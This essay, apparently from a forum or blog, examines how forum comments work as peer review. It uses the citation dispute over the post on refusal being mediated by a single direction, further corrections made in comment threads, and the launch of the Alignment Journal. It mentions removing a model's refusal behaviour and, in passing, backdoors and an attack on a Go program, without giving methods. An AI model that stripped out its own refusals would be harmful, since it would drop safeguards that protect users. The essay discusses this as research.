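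Zou and Hendrycks were not satisfied. They argued that making a model refuse less only takes a minus sign, so either experiment shows that one direction controls refusal. They added that knowingly omitting the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though they acknowledged that blog posts have weaker norms. Arditi rejected the charge.

By the day after the post went up, the team had added a related-work section. In it, they described section 6.2 of Zou's paper, said that it overlaps significantly with their own results on causing refusals, and noted that Zou's team did not report removing refusals. Arditi apologised for the omission and said the paper would have cited Zou anyway. The team also deleted a section telling readers how to cite the post.

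Hendrycks was right about the citation. The post included a request for others to cite it but left out some of the closest earlier work. He warned that if authors could do this freely, it would make sense to post research notes every day to claim ideas.

Arditi had the better case on duplication. Another researcher, who had earlier posted a less successful attempt to remove refusals, listed several new things in the work, including tests on many models and a permanent change to a model's weights. Hendrycks answered that the earlier paper had edited weights too. The researcher rechecked that paper and found only a method that retrains the model, which is different.

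The argument was also more hostile than it needed to be. Hendrycks's side added the sentence "This should be cited" to the first comment after Arditi had answered it, without marking the edit, so later readers could think Arditi had refused a polite request. One of Hendrycks's comments quickly fell to −18 karma. A commenter who knew all the post's authors thought both sides were assuming bad faith, and that Hendrycks and Zou deserved some thanks for improving the post. Hendrycks eventually wrote that the missing citation was no big deal if LessWrong is a place for rough drafts.

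A conference reviewer could have asked for the same citation, but in private and months later. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reached arXiv on 17 June with credit to Zou's team and a comparison with methods that add a direction. NeurIPS accepted it for its main track that year. Arditi's co-authors now included two people the post had thanked as reviewers.

Misconceptions about the post persisted after it was corrected. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote in a review that the paper had over 400 citations. Nanda often meets people who wrongly think it introduced steering vectors, the general technique of adding a direction to change a model's behaviour. Nanda had considered it standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions, and thought the team had "accidentally claimed some credit" for the idea. Many people hear about a popular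 result without reading its related-work section, so crediting earlier work there doesn't reach them.

Even after forum comments and acceptance at NeurIPS, the finding needed a correction, which came from new experiments almost two years after the post. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examined eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance and found that they correspond to different directions. Steering along any of them had similar effects on how often a model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it refused.

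### When comments change the work

In the refusal thread, one reader thought a few examples were not enough to show that a model still worked well without the refusal direction. Arditi agreed and said the paper would include proper tests. Someone then ran a quick check of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. The altered model scored 9.22 and the original 9.75. This was only weak evidence that the change had done no damage. The tester acknowledged in the thread that the original was a more heavily compressed copy, and a commenter explained that compression hurts this model unusually badly.

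Hendrycks had asked for a fuller related-work section before, on a post by Alex Turner about steering models. He had partly misread the post, because an odd break in the text made the section look shorter than it was. Another commenter counted about ten works in it. Turner still moved the scattered references into an appendix and added a paragraph. David Dalrymple, another researcher in the thread, said a peer reviewer could sensibly request a numerical comparison with a rival method. Raymond Arnold suggested thinking of a LessWrong post as "submitting to a journal" rather than publishing a finished paper, so that a comment about missing work is a normal part of the process.

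Readers also simplified the training objective in a later paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. Within days of the paper's release, Marks and Patel found that one part of the formula needed two terms instead of three. Hendrycks thanked them, said that this changed neither the performance nor the paper's claims, and was happy to make them authors.

Such clear cases are harder to find in 2025 and 2026. Readers' questions about subliminal learning revealed two limits of the results, but neither is in the post itself. *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies* has another example from May 2025 or earlier. The commenter gwern criticised an experiment on models' written reasoning because its intervention was unnatural. Arditi accepted the criticism but asked what gwern's broader conclusion meant. Gwern, an expert, had found a real weakness, but there is no sign that anyone reran the experiment.

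Forum attention can be uneven, as Jiachen Zhao's posts show. When a reader asked about a measurement in a post on a different refusal paper, Zhao explained that "refusal rate" meant how often the model answered "No" in a test that allowed only two replies. The exchange usefully clarified the paper but did not correct it. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* drew no comments, which isn't evidence of whether the paper is right.

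Authors may also make corrections without recording which comments prompted them, so the public cases probably understate how much comments help. An author can make that help easier to see by adding a dated note when a comment changes a post, as Arditi's team did.

### Writing for reviewers or for the forum

David Krueger, an academic who works on AI risk, argued in a LessWrong post that alignment researchers should do more to make their work readable and credible to existing academic fields. David Manheim, who helped turn two forum projects into papers, defended this view in the comments, saying that reviewed work demands clearer thinking. Manheim argued that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would quickly find that the work is not properly thought through or repeats earlier work the researchers had never heard of.

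Manheim also argued that authors who decide a paper is not worth the time give too little weight to other people, who get most of the benefit of publishing. Early-career researchers have a personal reason to publish too, because outsiders are more likely to take them seriously if they have a formal record. As a compromise, Manheim suggested starting with an arXiv paper, sending it to a journal for feedback, and deciding after the reviews whether to finish the process.

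A researcher who works on both neuroscience and alignment thought getting results into a machine-learning conference took too much effort. For some projects, it could halve the amount of research and discussion within the field, or do more harm if it changed which problems people chose. Posts take "absurdly less time" and can leave out the field's jargon to reach outsiders. The researcher reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them about their own work. Some replied that nobody except their collaborators and referees had ever read their paper so closely.

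Another former neuroscientist went further, saying that forum publishing has the virtues of peer review without the downsides. Experts discuss a journal article privately over many months, while anyone can read and join the discussion in a forum post's comments.

Rice and Manheim's experience of turning a post into a paper supports the argument about time. That argument is weaker for someone who already has a finished paper, because they only have to submit it, revise it and reply to reviewers.

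The claim that comments can replace review is weaker. The refusal thread supports it, since readers caught a missing citation in a day and tested the model themselves, but nobody did the same for Zhao's summary. A conference asks several reviewers to read every paper that passes the initial checks, popular or not. Some will read carelessly, but the author does not have to attract them.

Manheim's point about clarity also fits the refusal case. The team had left related work and detailed tests for the paper, and the forum version was less careful partly because they didn't think it needed to be. The evidence on reaching outsiders is less clear. It's impossible to tell how much the post, the preprint and the demonstration code each contributed to the paper's citations. Manheim also thought the neuroscience researcher was unusually good at contacting people, so most authors would probably reach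 fewer outsiders with posts alone.

Daniel Paleka, who also reviewed the refusal post and became a co-author of the paper, worried about what the forums reward. The field is growing fast, and people can gain a lot of status by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions. Paleka wrote that without agreed standards, authors have reasons to invent terminology, use impressive mathematics that doesn't lead to a useful claim, and seek "approval from alignment research insiders".

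The votes against Hendrycks partly fit this worry. Hendrycks complained of getting the same reaction almost every time they brought up academic standards on LessWrong. On another occasion, Hendrycks said that the community paid far more attention to backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) once a well-connected group studied them, although other researchers had worked on them for years. Still, people may have voted against the accusation or its tone rather than the request for a citation. The authors also added the citation despite the votes. One thread is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

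Paleka also worried that a separate research community tends to rediscover what others already know. The refusal post is a mild example. Paleka and another researcher had reviewed it in advance, but it was still posted without the most relevant citation. Paleka did not think mainstream machine learning was much better. After researchers showed they could beat a strong Go program with an odd strategy, a specialist in multi-agent systems said the underlying weakness was textbook material. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail.

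Paleka said that LessWrong readers could not judge one piece of technical theory. He advised putting a paper on arXiv and sending it to a venue with open reviews, where specialists would see it. Other authors can ask who could find a mistake in their paper. If few of those people read the forums, a lack of comments is no reason for confidence in the paper.

### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay and Riedel want their journal to combine public discussion with guaranteed review. In their April 2026 plans, they describe feedback on forums and other informal work as "extremely uneven and illegible", and say that usually only the most popular work gets deep expert review. "Illegible" here means that outsiders, such as funders or hiring committees, cannot easily tell what the feedback established.

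Alignment Journal was open to submissions from everyone by October 2026, after a period when authors needed an invitation. Some details had changed since April:

| | Plan in April 2026 | Rule at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay | Roughly $500 to $2,000 per review | Pay, with a bonus for early reviews |
| Public review | A "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper | A review summary with every published paper |
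| Preprints | Encouraged | Required, with the authors' names |
| Finding reviewers | Announce papers on the journal's site, X and the Alignment Forum, and let researchers volunteer | List papers on the journal's homepage and let researchers volunteer |

The April plan included a sample pay scale. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the public summary. A normal review of a 20-page paper, submitted one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, submitted two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders considered about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical US research paper costs at least $50,000 to produce.

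They had already tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. It offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the summary. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the total with the summary was about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. By April, the organisers had not paid anyone or surveyed the reviewers, and every reviewer had the same offer, so the trial cannot show that the money made a difference.

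The summaries look more promising. A reviewer writes 150 to 500 words to help people decide whether to read the paper, covering its weaknesses and how it relates to earlier work. Authors can ask for changes or withdraw the paper, but they do not have to agree with the summary. One ODYSSEY reviewer called a theorem about neural networks a fairly simple but useful extension of known results. Another warned that a decision theory paper relied on strong assumptions and that its proofs might disappoint mathematicians. Two calm sentences like these would have settled much of the argument over the refusal post, and readers would have found them beside the paper instead of deep in a comment thread.

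The founders planned to keep reviewers anonymous until a paper was accepted and then publish their names by default. They also planned to allow AI tools. Specialised AI reviews cost about $30 to $50 per paper, and the founders expected to show them to reviewers only after the reviewers had posted their own reports, to avoid influencing those reports.

The journal will not suit most papers that reach the forums from fellowships. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, published in September 2026, a paper's main claim should still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Editors will normally reject benchmarks without review. They will do the same with attacks and defences that do not engage with theory, and with interpretability findings that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The refusal paper might well have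 failed this test. The journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. It also welcomes refutations of published results and failed attempts at a theory, which conferences often undervalue.

A preprint on arXiv or any of four other archives satisfies the preprint rule. The rule also allows exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate archive doesn't accept, which could help a conceptual paper that arXiv won't take before peer review. The paper still needs a strong technical or conceptual contribution, because the editors reject position essays without one.

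An author must also choose between the journal and a conference. The journal does not allow authors to publish the same work elsewhere, although it will consider a substantially expanded version of a conference paper. A forum post does not create this conflict, so an author can post a summary and use the comments to improve the submission.

Finding reviewers will be the hard part. In October, the homepage listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two of the papers had none. But these papers have an editor whose job is to find someone to read them, unlike a paper waiting for comments on LessWrong.
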